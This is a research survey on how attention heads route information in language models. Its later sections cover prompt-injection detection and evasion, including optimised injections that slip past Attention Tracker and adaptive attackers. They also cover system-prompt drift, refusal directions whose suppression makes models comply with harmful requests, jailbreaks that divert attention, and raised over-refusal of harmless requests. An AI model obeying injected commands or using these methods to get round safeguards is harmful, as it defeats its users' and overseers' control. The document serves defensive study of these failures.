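Parameter decomposition avoids one weakness of a replacement because it keeps the original model's weights and divides them into parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

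W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where each piece reads the direction v_c from its input and writes the direction u_c. A remainder makes up any difference from the original matrix. The pieces can outnumber the dimensions of the matrix, unlike in a singular value decomposition.

A second network learns to estimate which pieces are necessary at each token, and training reduces how many it marks as necessary. Removing any combination of the other pieces, completely or partly, should leave the model's output roughly the same. There are too many combinations to check, so the method tests random ones and searches for those that change the output most. This prevents the decomposition from counting two pieces as unnecessary just because they cancel each other out.

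The researchers applied the method to a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. It used about 10,000 pieces in total, of which about 205 were necessary at an average token. The second attention layer had 15 pieces for queries and 48 for keys. Each combination of a query piece c and a key piece d contributes to the score of head h:

(v_c · x_q) (u_(c,h)ᵀ R u_(d,h)) (v_d · x_k).

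R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. The two outer terms measure what is present in the text. Only the middle term differs between heads, so one pair of pieces can describe a behavior that several heads share. The 15 × 48 = 720 pairs cover all six heads.

One pair makes heads attend to recent tokens. Both pieces are necessary at nearly every token, and they raise the score strongly at short distances. The effect is largest in the head that attends most to the previous token, but it also occurs in several others. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

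The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. This pair tends to raise the attention score at longer distances, and different heads attend to boundaries at different ranges. Attending to boundaries could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but the researchers did not trace how later layers use this boundary information.

A more specific query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually necessary only if "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, because these words activate the key pieces that match it. Together, the pieces detect phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", but they sometimes make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The attention scores reveal this mistake, which a list of correctly detected phrases would not show.

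The decomposition is still far from exact. When the researchers kept only the necessary pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The model's predictions held up under a short search for harmful combinations of removals, but a search eight times as long found combinations that changed them drastically. The model is also tiny compared with those that people use.

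*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended the general approach to Qwen-3-8B, a model over 100 times larger. The method decomposes activations and weights together and ties each piece of a weight matrix to the features it reads or writes, which narrows down the many possible ways to divide the weights. Training also measures errors at the matrix being studied, which helps the method scale. The method recovered mechanisms from the indirect object identification circuit, an important check because other researchers had already studied that circuit in detail. However, because the pieces are tied to features, the method again depends partly on how well those features describe the model.

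### Is attention superposition real?

Several of these results suggest that the natural units of attention do not match the heads. Restricting features to single heads gave worse results, which Jermyn and colleagues called a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition. After the experiments across layers, they wrote that they were more confident it occurs in real models.

He and colleagues counted the fewest original heads needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa unit's output in Pythia-160M. They report in the main text that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but their detailed count puts the share at about half. About a quarter of units come mainly from two heads, a quarter from three or more, and the rest from one.

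Yet a year after the Anthropic tests, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of a unit that extends over several heads in a real language model, though they suspect such units exist. To confirm it, they would want to see a behavior that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are examined together.

The existing evidence doesn't meet this standard because heads can perform the same function without superposition. Suppose two heads both continue repeated text, and each is easy to understand alone. A multi-token transcoder can describe their shared behavior with one feature, but a version restricted to single heads needs two. The Lorsa unit for "you" may be such a case, since it comes almost equally from two original heads, both of which are induction heads.

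Heads may also share a job to carry more information, since each head can read only a limited number of dimensions from the residual stream. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the heads that attended to recent tokens mostly seemed to read different parts of the residual stream, though the evidence was weak. If so, they follow the same routing rule but move different content. The paper reserves the term "attention superposition" for layers whose heads share more computations than there are heads, and this example doesn't establish that.

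Heads that share a job make routing harder to explain whether or not they are in superposition, but the remedy depends on the cause. If several heads do the same readable job, researchers can group them and explain the shared rule once. They first need a method to separate the fragments when each head mixes fragments of many jobs.

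## Can models be trained so that their routing is easier to read?

The methods described so far give a simpler description of a trained model's attention without changing the model. Researchers can also train models so that the attention itself is simpler. One approach is to retrain an existing model so that its heads connect very few positions. Another is to train a new model in which nearly all the weights are zero.

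### Closing most of the connections

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues retrained language models to use as few attention edges as possible. An attention edge connects a query position to a key position in one head, whereas the edges of an attribution graph link features. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so in an ordinary model a little information can flow along every attention edge. Draye and colleagues give each edge an on-off gate. This technique comes from *SPARTAN* (2024), which used it in a transformer that predicts how a scene of objects will change.

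The gate A_ij between query position i and key position j is open (1) with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and closed (0) otherwise. The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns any score into a probability. Writing P_ij for the ordinary softmax weight, the head adds up the values as

Σ_j A_ij P_ij v_j.

The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so researchers can load the original model's weights without changing them. The expected number of open gates in layer l is

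E|A_l| = Σ_i Σ_j σ(q_i · k_j).

Training minimises this number, summed over all layers, on the condition that the model still predicts text well:

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ.

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token, and τ is a target close to the original model's value. To enforce the condition, Draye and colleagues solve

max over λ > 0, min over θ, of Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ),

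where θ stands for the model's weights. The multiplier λ grows when the loss is above the target, so that training concentrates on prediction. When the loss is below the target, λ shrinks and training concentrates on closing gates.

For example, suppose a head gives three positions scores of 2, 1 and 0 (ignoring the square-root scaling). Their gates are open with probabilities 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, so the expected number of open gates is 2.11. If the model needs only the first position, training can move the scores to 3, −3 and −3. The expected number of open gates then falls to 1.05, and the first position gets a softmax weight of 0.995.

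The gate acts after softmax, so closing it doesn't raise the weights on the other positions. A head can therefore write nothing by closing all its gates, without using an attention sink. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token was close to zero from layer 5 onward.

### How much sparser did the models become?

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
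| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target. At the target, the small rise in loss means that the OLMo model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability on average. It kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

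In a text of 64 tokens, the mask allows each head 2,080 possible edges. If the 0.22% refers to these, an average GPT-2 head uses about five. Some heads are almost entirely inactive, and others keep clear patterns.

The training texts are short, which limits what the results show. OLMo-7B can normally read only 2,048 tokens, and a model searching a long document has many more positions to choose from. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues retrained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. About 0.4% of its attention remained active, and both it and a model with ordinary attention found hidden facts and passkeys in long texts about 92% of the time. But these tasks mostly require finding one item, so they may be unusually easy with few edges. The team did not study circuits at this length.

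### Smaller circuits, and fewer heads per feature edge

Draye and colleagues next looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, this set contained 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the retrained one. Across the other tasks, including the indirect object task, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

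The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in edges. Closed edges carry no information, so a model with more than 99% of its edges closed will almost inevitably have circuits with fewer edges. But the training does not directly penalise the number of heads.

Retraining also makes it easier to work out which heads carried an edge in an attribution graph. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and built ten graphs. To measure a head's share of a feature edge, they recomputed the edge without the paths through that head and took the difference. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the retrained model. Computing the shares for one graph took minutes instead of hours because the computation could skip the closed connections. There are no such results for OLMo-7B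 because training its transcoders would have cost too much.

### Training with sparse weights from the start

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took the other approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron and each dimension of a query, key or value could connect to only a few parts of the residual stream.

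They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks shows both why a head attends to a token and what it copies from it. An early MLP has one neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later head uses the first neuron's output in its key and the second's in its value. The query at the last token is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark whether it is single or double, and the value carries which of the two it is. A researcher can read this from the weights without a feature dictionary.

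Sparse weights do not necessarily make an attention pattern sparse. One model with sparse weights computes how many brackets should close a list using a head that attends equally to every token. The head averages a signal for open brackets, and the result indicates how deeply the list is nested. A second head uses this average in its query and attends strongly only when the average is high enough. The first head's pattern has as many edges as possible, yet its explanation is short. Sparse post-training, by contrast, leaves few edges but does not simplify the queries and keys that determine them.

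These examples show that sparse weights can make attention readable, but the later measurements mostly concern MLPs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights, had a language model describe the text where each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions passed this test for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. All of these weights came from MLPs. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left attention unchanged and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. Descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.61 in an ordinary model with the same loss.

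Compute is the main obstacle to using sparse weights in large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce or fully explain the most capable models.

A small circuit can also misrepresent the sparse model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then compared some of the circuits with the full models. One model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and one of its heads attended strongly from the last token to the name. The extracted circuit contained no part of that head's queries or keys, so in the circuit the head attended equally to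 every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because the values it kept were active only on names. It did the task with content alone, without the routing that the full model used.

Drori attributes the problem to the method of extracting circuits, not to sparse training. Drori also replaced removed parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The example still shows why researchers need to check an explanation of routing against the full model's attention patterns as well as its answers.

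### Does the retrained model explain the original?

After training changes a model's weights, the model may reach the same answers by a different route. If so, its new circuits explain the trained model but may reveal little about the original. Draye and colleagues write that they expect training to reorganise the original circuit and do not aim to preserve it.

Their measurements suggest that retraining changed the model a good deal. On two tasks in GPT-2, about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after retraining. The team also compared each head's open edges after retraining with the same number of its strongest original edges. Only 5% to 10% matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Some of this difference may just reflect the loss of attention sinks, but the low overlap still makes an edge in the retrained model weak evidence for the same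 edge in the original.

*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) shows how readily a model can adapt to routing imposed on it. The experiments added gates to the attention of a 31-million-parameter model and compared learned gates with gates that stayed random. The table gives the perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The model scored 37.3 without gates.

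| | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained together with the gates | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Model frozen, only learned gates trained | 37.3 | 46.9 |

Gates that learned where to attend did almost no better than random gates when the rest of the model could adapt. Good performance after joint training is therefore poor evidence that the gates found the routes the original model used. The comparison with sparse post-training is loose, though, because these gates had their own weights and no penalty for being open, and the model was trained with them from scratch.

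Barez and colleagues write that sparse post-training suggests many attention patterns may be redundant noise, but the original model may have relied on edges that it could do without after days of retraining. Tests without retraining are better evidence. In Qwen3-1.7B, Aquino-Michaels kept only the 64 strongest of 512 key positions for each query, and perplexity rose from 11.52 to 11.57. That supports the idea that most edges are unnecessary in the original model, but the test kept an eighth of them, far more than the 0.4% left after sparse post-training.

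Researchers can test whether an explanation found in a sparse model also holds for an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the bracket circuit that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability made this error, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism, although long lists could cause the error for other reasons.

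Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This is direct evidence of a correspondence between the two models, but the signal they changed was content, and they did not test whether changing a key in the sparse model would redirect attention in the ordinary one.

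Another option stays closer to the original weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, which gives intermediate units with few connections. In one head of GPT-2 small, this closely reproduced the original attention pattern, and removing a single query unit sent much of the attention to the first token. The team chose this head after searching for strong candidates, so it may not be typical. When they replaced every attention and MLP matrix in the model, the errors accumulated, and they had to retrain the nonzero values to reduce the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. The objection about retraining applies to that version too, although its pattern of connections still comes from the original weights.

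The objection matters less if people use the retrained model itself, because its circuits then explain the system in use, regardless of how the original worked. This is conceivable because sparse post-training reduces performance only slightly at 7 billion parameters, but nobody has shown the same for the largest models or for long conversations.

### Why was this edge chosen?

Even in a model that people use directly, a sparse pattern shows which positions a head reads from but not the rule that selects them. In the Aunt Sally prompt, several rules would produce the same edge to "Sally", so removing all the other edges would not show which rule the head uses.

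An edge to a position also doesn't show that the head read the word there, because earlier layers mix information between positions. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* and found only a weak relationship between each input word and the internal vector at its position, with or without sparse attention.

How likely a gate is to open depends only on the score for its own pair of positions, so a QK attribution of that score can explain it without considering competing positions. The softmax weight on an open edge still depends on the scores of those competing positions.

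Draye and colleagues needed this further step when they examined how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the retrained model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer, while the original model needed more than forty heads to carry the same share. To find out why the five heads attended to "large", they traced which features affected the heads' queries and keys. Features for "opposite" and "large" contributed to the keys, and features for bracketed words contributed to the queries. Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, although in that model the "opposite" features acted through the queries. Heads in the two models may therefore attend to the word for different reasons, which would not be visible from their attention patterns alone.

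## Does following the right instruction depend on routing?

When a company builds a product on a language model, the model's input usually comes from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions at the start of the conversation, such as "always reply in French". The user makes requests, and tools return web pages, emails or files. The software joins all of this into one sequence and tags each part with its source. Training teaches the model to give some sources more authority than others, but every part passes through the same layers, and nothing in the architecture enforces the tags.

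This arrangement can fail in at least two ways. In a prompt injection, someone hides a command in a document or web page, and the model obeys it while working for the user. In system-prompt loss, the model gradually stops following the system prompt as a conversation gets longer. Either failure could come from routing or from content:

| Failure | If the cause is routing | If the cause is content |
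|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Heads that should read the user's request attend to the hidden command instead | The model represents the hidden command as if it came from the user or developer |
| System-prompt loss | Later positions attend too little to the system prompt | Later positions still read the system prompt, but something else they represent, such as a different persona, outweighs it |

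The causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so the residual streams at the system prompt are the same in the eighth round of a conversation as in the first. A long conversation therefore can't overwrite the system prompt (unless the software trims the text). It can only change how later positions read the prompt and how they use what they read. The same is true of a user's request that comes before a document containing an injection.

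### Detecting injections from attention

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, looked at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer. In some heads, this token attended mostly to the original instruction when the document was harmless, and much less when the document contained a competing command. Kinds of attack that succeeded more often also produced a larger drop. They turned this "distraction effect" into a detector:

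1. Take 30 harmless sentences and a simple instruction, then make a second copy of each sentence with a competing command added.
2. For each head, add up the last token's attention to the instruction. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this total for the normal and the attacked inputs.
3. Keep the head if μ_normal − 4σ_normal > μ_attack + 4σ_attack.
4. On a new input, average the kept heads' attention to the instruction. Flag the input if this "focus score" is below a threshold.

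For example, a head with means of 0.7 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.05 passes, because the means differ by 0.5, more than the required 0.4. It would fail if the standard deviations were 0.07. In Llama 3 8B, the rule kept about 0.3% of the heads.

Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, where guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another.

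Both benchmarks use short, simple inputs. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the same five models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides commands in the data an AI agent retrieves with its tools. The average AUROC fell to 0.57. Choosing the heads from AgentDojo examples raised it only to 0.62, but a classifier that gave every head its own weight reached 0.94.

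One likely reason is that attention did not always move away from the user's request. In the smallest model, about 42% of the heads gave the request a larger share of their attention under attack, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards such heads. The new classifier did not generalise well either, scoring at most 0.65 on AgentDojo when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on other datasets. These figures are rough because there were only 51 AgentDojo examples, but they suggest that no single attention shift marks every injection.

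Attackers can also avoid this shift in attention. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used an optimiser to adjust the text around a hidden command so that the model would obey the command without triggering Attention Tracker. The detector missed 66% of these injections on one benchmark and all of them on another, and every injection it missed also worked. Although the test covered only one small model and a few dozen examples, it shows that an injection can succeed without a large drop in attention in the heads that Attention Tracker measures. Attention in other heads may still have shifted.

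### Mistaking who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that the main problem is what the model represents. They trained linear classifiers, called role probes, to read from a token's internal vector whether the model treats the token as system, user or tool text, or as its own reasoning or answer. The training data was the same web text inside different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. "Userness" is the probability a probe gives to the user role.

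The probes also responded to style. When Ye and colleagues put users' messages from real conversations inside tags for tool output, Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in four open models. It should have fallen to nearly zero if the tags determined how the models represented the source.

They then placed the same command in web pages using 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command had the lowest Userness and 70% when it had the highest. Userness still predicted whether the agent obeyed after they controlled for the role each framing claimed.

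In another experiment, the injected text imitated the style of the model's own reasoning. Rewording the text to remove that style but keep the argument lowered the success rate from 61% to 10%. The probe's rating of the text as the model's own reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%.

This is good evidence that wording affects both the represented role and the model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the represented role causes the behavior, because rewording a text also changes its other properties, including its keys and values. Role and routing are also hard to separate. The word "send" has the same embedding in a user's message as in a web page, so the model can represent where the word came from only by attending to earlier text, such as the tag or the preceding sentences. A role error may therefore begin as a routing error in an earlier layer.

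### Noticing an injection and obeying it

A model can recognise an injection and refuse it, so detecting an injection does not necessarily predict whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared several detectors on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each of two open models. They calculated AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks. One detector, PIShield, is a classifier trained to distinguish injected inputs from clean ones using the residual stream at the last token. Another, the role probe, measured how much the injected text resembled system text.

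| Detector | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention and role were more closely associated with whether the model obeyed an injection, while PIShield was more closely associated with whether one was present. An obvious attack may be easy both to recognise and to reject. Gupta and Tembey also cite *BASIS* (2026), which trained one probe to detect injections and another to predict which would succeed. The first probe detected injections perfectly but scored only 0.71 at predicting success, compared with 0.95 for the second.

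The attention result fits a routing explanation but does not establish one. A model has to read a command to carry it out, so the shift in attention at the last token could be a consequence of an earlier mistake about which instruction to follow. The successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in wording or length.

### Changing where heads attend

Experiments that alter attention directly provide stronger evidence. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a small set of learned gates to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B without changing the original weights. The software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. Each head has a gate g between 0 and 1 for every pair of query and key labels, and adds log g to the attention score. This multiplies the key token's weight by g before the softmax normalizes the weights.

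Suppose a head gives the user's request and a hidden command equal scores, so each gets half of the attention. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request gets 0.91 of the attention and the command gets 0.09. The head's queries, keys and values stay the same, so the gates change only its routing.

To test the gates, Shilov and colleagues trained other language models to rewrite injections until they worked. The best of these attackers succeeded on 97% of test goals against the original GPT-OSS-20B and on 10% with the gates. For Llama, the rate fell from 99% to 1%. An attack with full access to GPT-OSS-20B's internals still reached a 50% success rate with the gates, but it needed about three times as much computation as without them.

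The effect of reducing attention to untrusted text depends on which heads change. When the researchers reduced it in every head of GPT-OSS-20B to about a tenth of its usual relative weight, attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 1.5% of the time, but the model completed only 51% of its tasks. With learned gates, attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time and the model completed 60% of its tasks. Reading a document and obeying it therefore seem to depend partly on different heads. The separation is incomplete, since the gates cut Llama's task completion from 34% to 18% on another agent benchmark.

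A minority of heads learned to attend more to untrusted text. With only these heads' gates on, GPT-OSS-20B reported 28% of the injections in a set of emails, compared with 11% for the original model. With all the gates on, it reported 3%. Blocking attention to a hidden command can thus make a model safer but less likely to warn the user.

These experiments show that changing the routing can prevent an injection from working, but not that the failure began with routing. If a model represented a hidden command as the user's words, stopping later heads from reading the command would prevent the harm without correcting that representation. The gates may partly block the command and partly correct its represented role. Shilov and colleagues applied Ye and colleagues' role probes and found that the gates also lowered the Userness of injected text. This supports the idea that represented roles depend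 on earlier attention, although the gates also supply trust labels that the original model never had.

Changing the content also works. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found a direction in the residual stream by comparing episodes that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. Subtracting this direction from every token of a tool's output cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from about 70% to roughly a quarter of that on the two models tested most thoroughly. Later heads compute both their keys and their values from the altered vectors, so the subtraction may work by making the text less likely to attract attention, by changing what the heads copy, or both.

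A pattern-versus-value test could help separate these explanations by comparing two matched versions of a hidden command, one that the model obeys and one that it ignores. If the test suggested that routing explained the difference, QK attribution could show whether features for "this comes from the user" had led heads to attend to the command.

### Losing the system prompt over a long conversation

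In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a chatbot keeps following its system prompt by having two copies talk to each other under different system prompts. They wrote 100 prompts whose effects a short program could check, such as an instruction to reply in French. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer. Over eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less, and began to follow the instructions given to the other chatbot.

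Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the system prompt was fading. Softmax alone would cause some fading, because it divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens. If every token has the same score, a system prompt of 100 tokens gets half of the attention when there are 100 other tokens, but only 5% when there are 1,900. To still get half, the system prompt's tokens would need scores about 2.9 higher than the others.

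In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone would have produced a steady decline, so the other speaker's messages or the start of a new turn seems to matter as well. But this is one head, in a different model from the one in which the drift was measured, and the paper presents the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis.

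They also tested it by raising the attention to the system prompt, using a method called split-softmax. It takes the share π of attention that a head gives to the system prompt and replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2, and the share left for the rest of the text drops from 0.96 to 0.8. The method made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompt more consistently, but somewhat lowered its general knowledge scores. For the same drop in those scores, it did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt during the conversation.

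More attention can strengthen a system prompt, but the experiment does not establish that lost attention had weakened it, because extra attention could help even if the prompt had weakened for another reason. Split-softmax worked best early in the conversation, whereas repeating the prompt worked better later, when more attention had been lost. A repeated prompt is closer to the reply and gives the model new positions to read from, so we can't tell whether routing or content explains its advantage late in the conversation.

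These models are now old, but the problem persists. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that several kinds of model follow instructions less well as conversations get longer. This may also have a content explanation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space along which models move away from their usual persona during long conversations, especially with vulnerable users or when the talk turns to the model itself. A model could then read its system prompt as before but respond to it as a different character. Routing could also cause the shift, if the persona depends on continuing to read the system prompt.

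Ye and colleagues found a related problem in long system prompts. The further a token was from the start, the less the model represented it as system text, and inserting extra system tags did not help. This could explain why instructions near the end of a long system prompt have less authority. It does not explain why an instruction at the start would lose authority later in a conversation, since its position and representation stay the same.

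Luger and colleagues observe that researchers have focused less on heads that often attend over long distances. They suggest that future work could study how the system prompt guides a model throughout a conversation.

### How far does each failure depend on routing?

Prompt injection depends on routing because certain heads have to attend to the hidden command for it to take effect, and the gating experiments are good causal evidence for this. The original mistake is more likely to involve content than routing. The model represents text that sounds like a user as the user's text, which could then cause later heads to process it as an instruction to follow. Explaining those heads' attention patterns therefore also requires explaining the role features behind them, and a detector that checks only for attention leaving the user's request will miss some attacks.

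Routing is a plausible but unproven reason that models stop following the system prompt as a conversation goes on. The prompt's own representation cannot fade, so the model may be attending to it less, and restoring attention to it does help. But a change in persona or a build-up of competing instructions could produce the same failure. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to trace the heads that read the system prompt in a current model over many turns, and test whether restoring only those heads' original attention to it makes the model follow the prompt again.

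## Do refusals and hidden triggers depend on routing?

To refuse a dangerous request, a chatbot has to detect that the request is harmful and change its reply accordingly. Similarly, a model with a backdoor is trained to behave normally until it detects a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, in its input. In both cases, researchers have found features that represent the relevant fact and attention heads that seem to move it to where the model uses it.

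### The refusal direction

The best evidence that refusal depends on content comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises. They found a single direction in activation space that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. Models complied with harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. The researchers did not deliberately change where any head attends, but routing could still play a role because later heads compute their queries and keys from the altered vectors.

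The result has held up in newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found such a direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and confirmed that it had the expected effects. Other work suggests that one direction is too simple a description. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. An analysis with SAEs suggested that this is because the different kinds share a core of refusal features, while more specific features shape the style of the refusal.

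Models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which is the finding most relevant to routing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work is also summarised in *Minionese*, found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. In a chat model, those later tokens are formatting that marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. They are the same for every request, so any information about the request at those positions must have come through attention.

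Refusal therefore requires information to move between positions, but heads need not attend to different positions for harmful and harmless requests. A head could attend to the last word of every request and copy the information there. The routing would then be the same each time, and only the copied information would differ.

### Heads that affect refusal

Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much less likely a refusal becomes without each attention head. As *SafeSeek* (2026) recounts, they then searched for the group of heads with the largest combined effect and found that safety often depends on a small share of the heads. Their measure does not separate where a head attends from what it writes.

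In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) came closer to testing routing because they chose heads by their attention patterns. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb". Their "detection heads" are those whose attention from the last token to that word rises most when the word is harmful. Separately, they identified "refusal heads", which write along a refusal direction while the model generates its reply.

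To test whether the first group influences the second, they swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair. In five of six models, giving the harmful prompt the outputs from the neutral one closed 20% to 35% of the gap in what the refusal heads wrote, and the opposite swap closed 39% to 71%. In the sixth, Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18%. Removing detection heads also weakened the refusal heads much more than removing the same number of random heads did.

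Strengthening these heads, along with some MLP neurons in certain models, raised the average share of safe responses under one kind of attack from 43% to 70% and lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 1.7 points. However, five of the six models also refused borderline but harmless requests more often. In Mistral 7B, for example, the refusal rate on these requests rose from 32% to 48%.

The swaps exchanged the heads' whole outputs, so they do not show whether the attention patterns or the values mattered. Testing the patterns and values of the detection heads separately could help answer this.

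### From detecting harm to refusing

Models can detect the same sensitive content but respond to it differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studied how models respond to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. In four models, a linear classifier could identify these questions from the model's activations with 94% to 99% accuracy. Yet Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% of them with propaganda, while GLM-4-9B answered 88% of them accurately. The paper uses "routing" for whatever links a detected concept to a response, which can include MLPs as well as the movement of information between positions.

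Frank looked for the heads involved in this link in a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), and found a "gate" head in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen, this head attends to the sensitive word when there is one and to punctuation in a matched harmless prompt. Later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal towards refusal, but attend mostly to formatting. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

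The gate has only a small effect by itself. People judged 33 responses from Phi under each condition. The unmodified model refused all 33 times, the model without the gate refused 32 times, and the model without a group of ten heads from several layers refused only 8 times. In Gemma, even a broad intervention reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30. So the heads identified in one model can be crucial to refusal as a group, while those identified in another hardly affect the final answer.

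Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that a few heads decide whether a model refuses. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched heads individually and found that patching the most effective one reversed only 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests, while patching any one head reversed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that the most important parts of a refusal circuit can be MLPs rather than heads. Attention could still play a role, since an MLP can act on a request only after heads have brought information about it to the MLP's position. But ordinary, widespread attention to the request might supply that information without any specialised safety heads.

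According to *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), jailbreaks can work by drawing certain heads' attention away from safety-relevant text, even when removing those heads barely changes how often the model refuses. Other heads may compensate for the missing ones, so removing heads can understate how much refusal depends on where heads attend.

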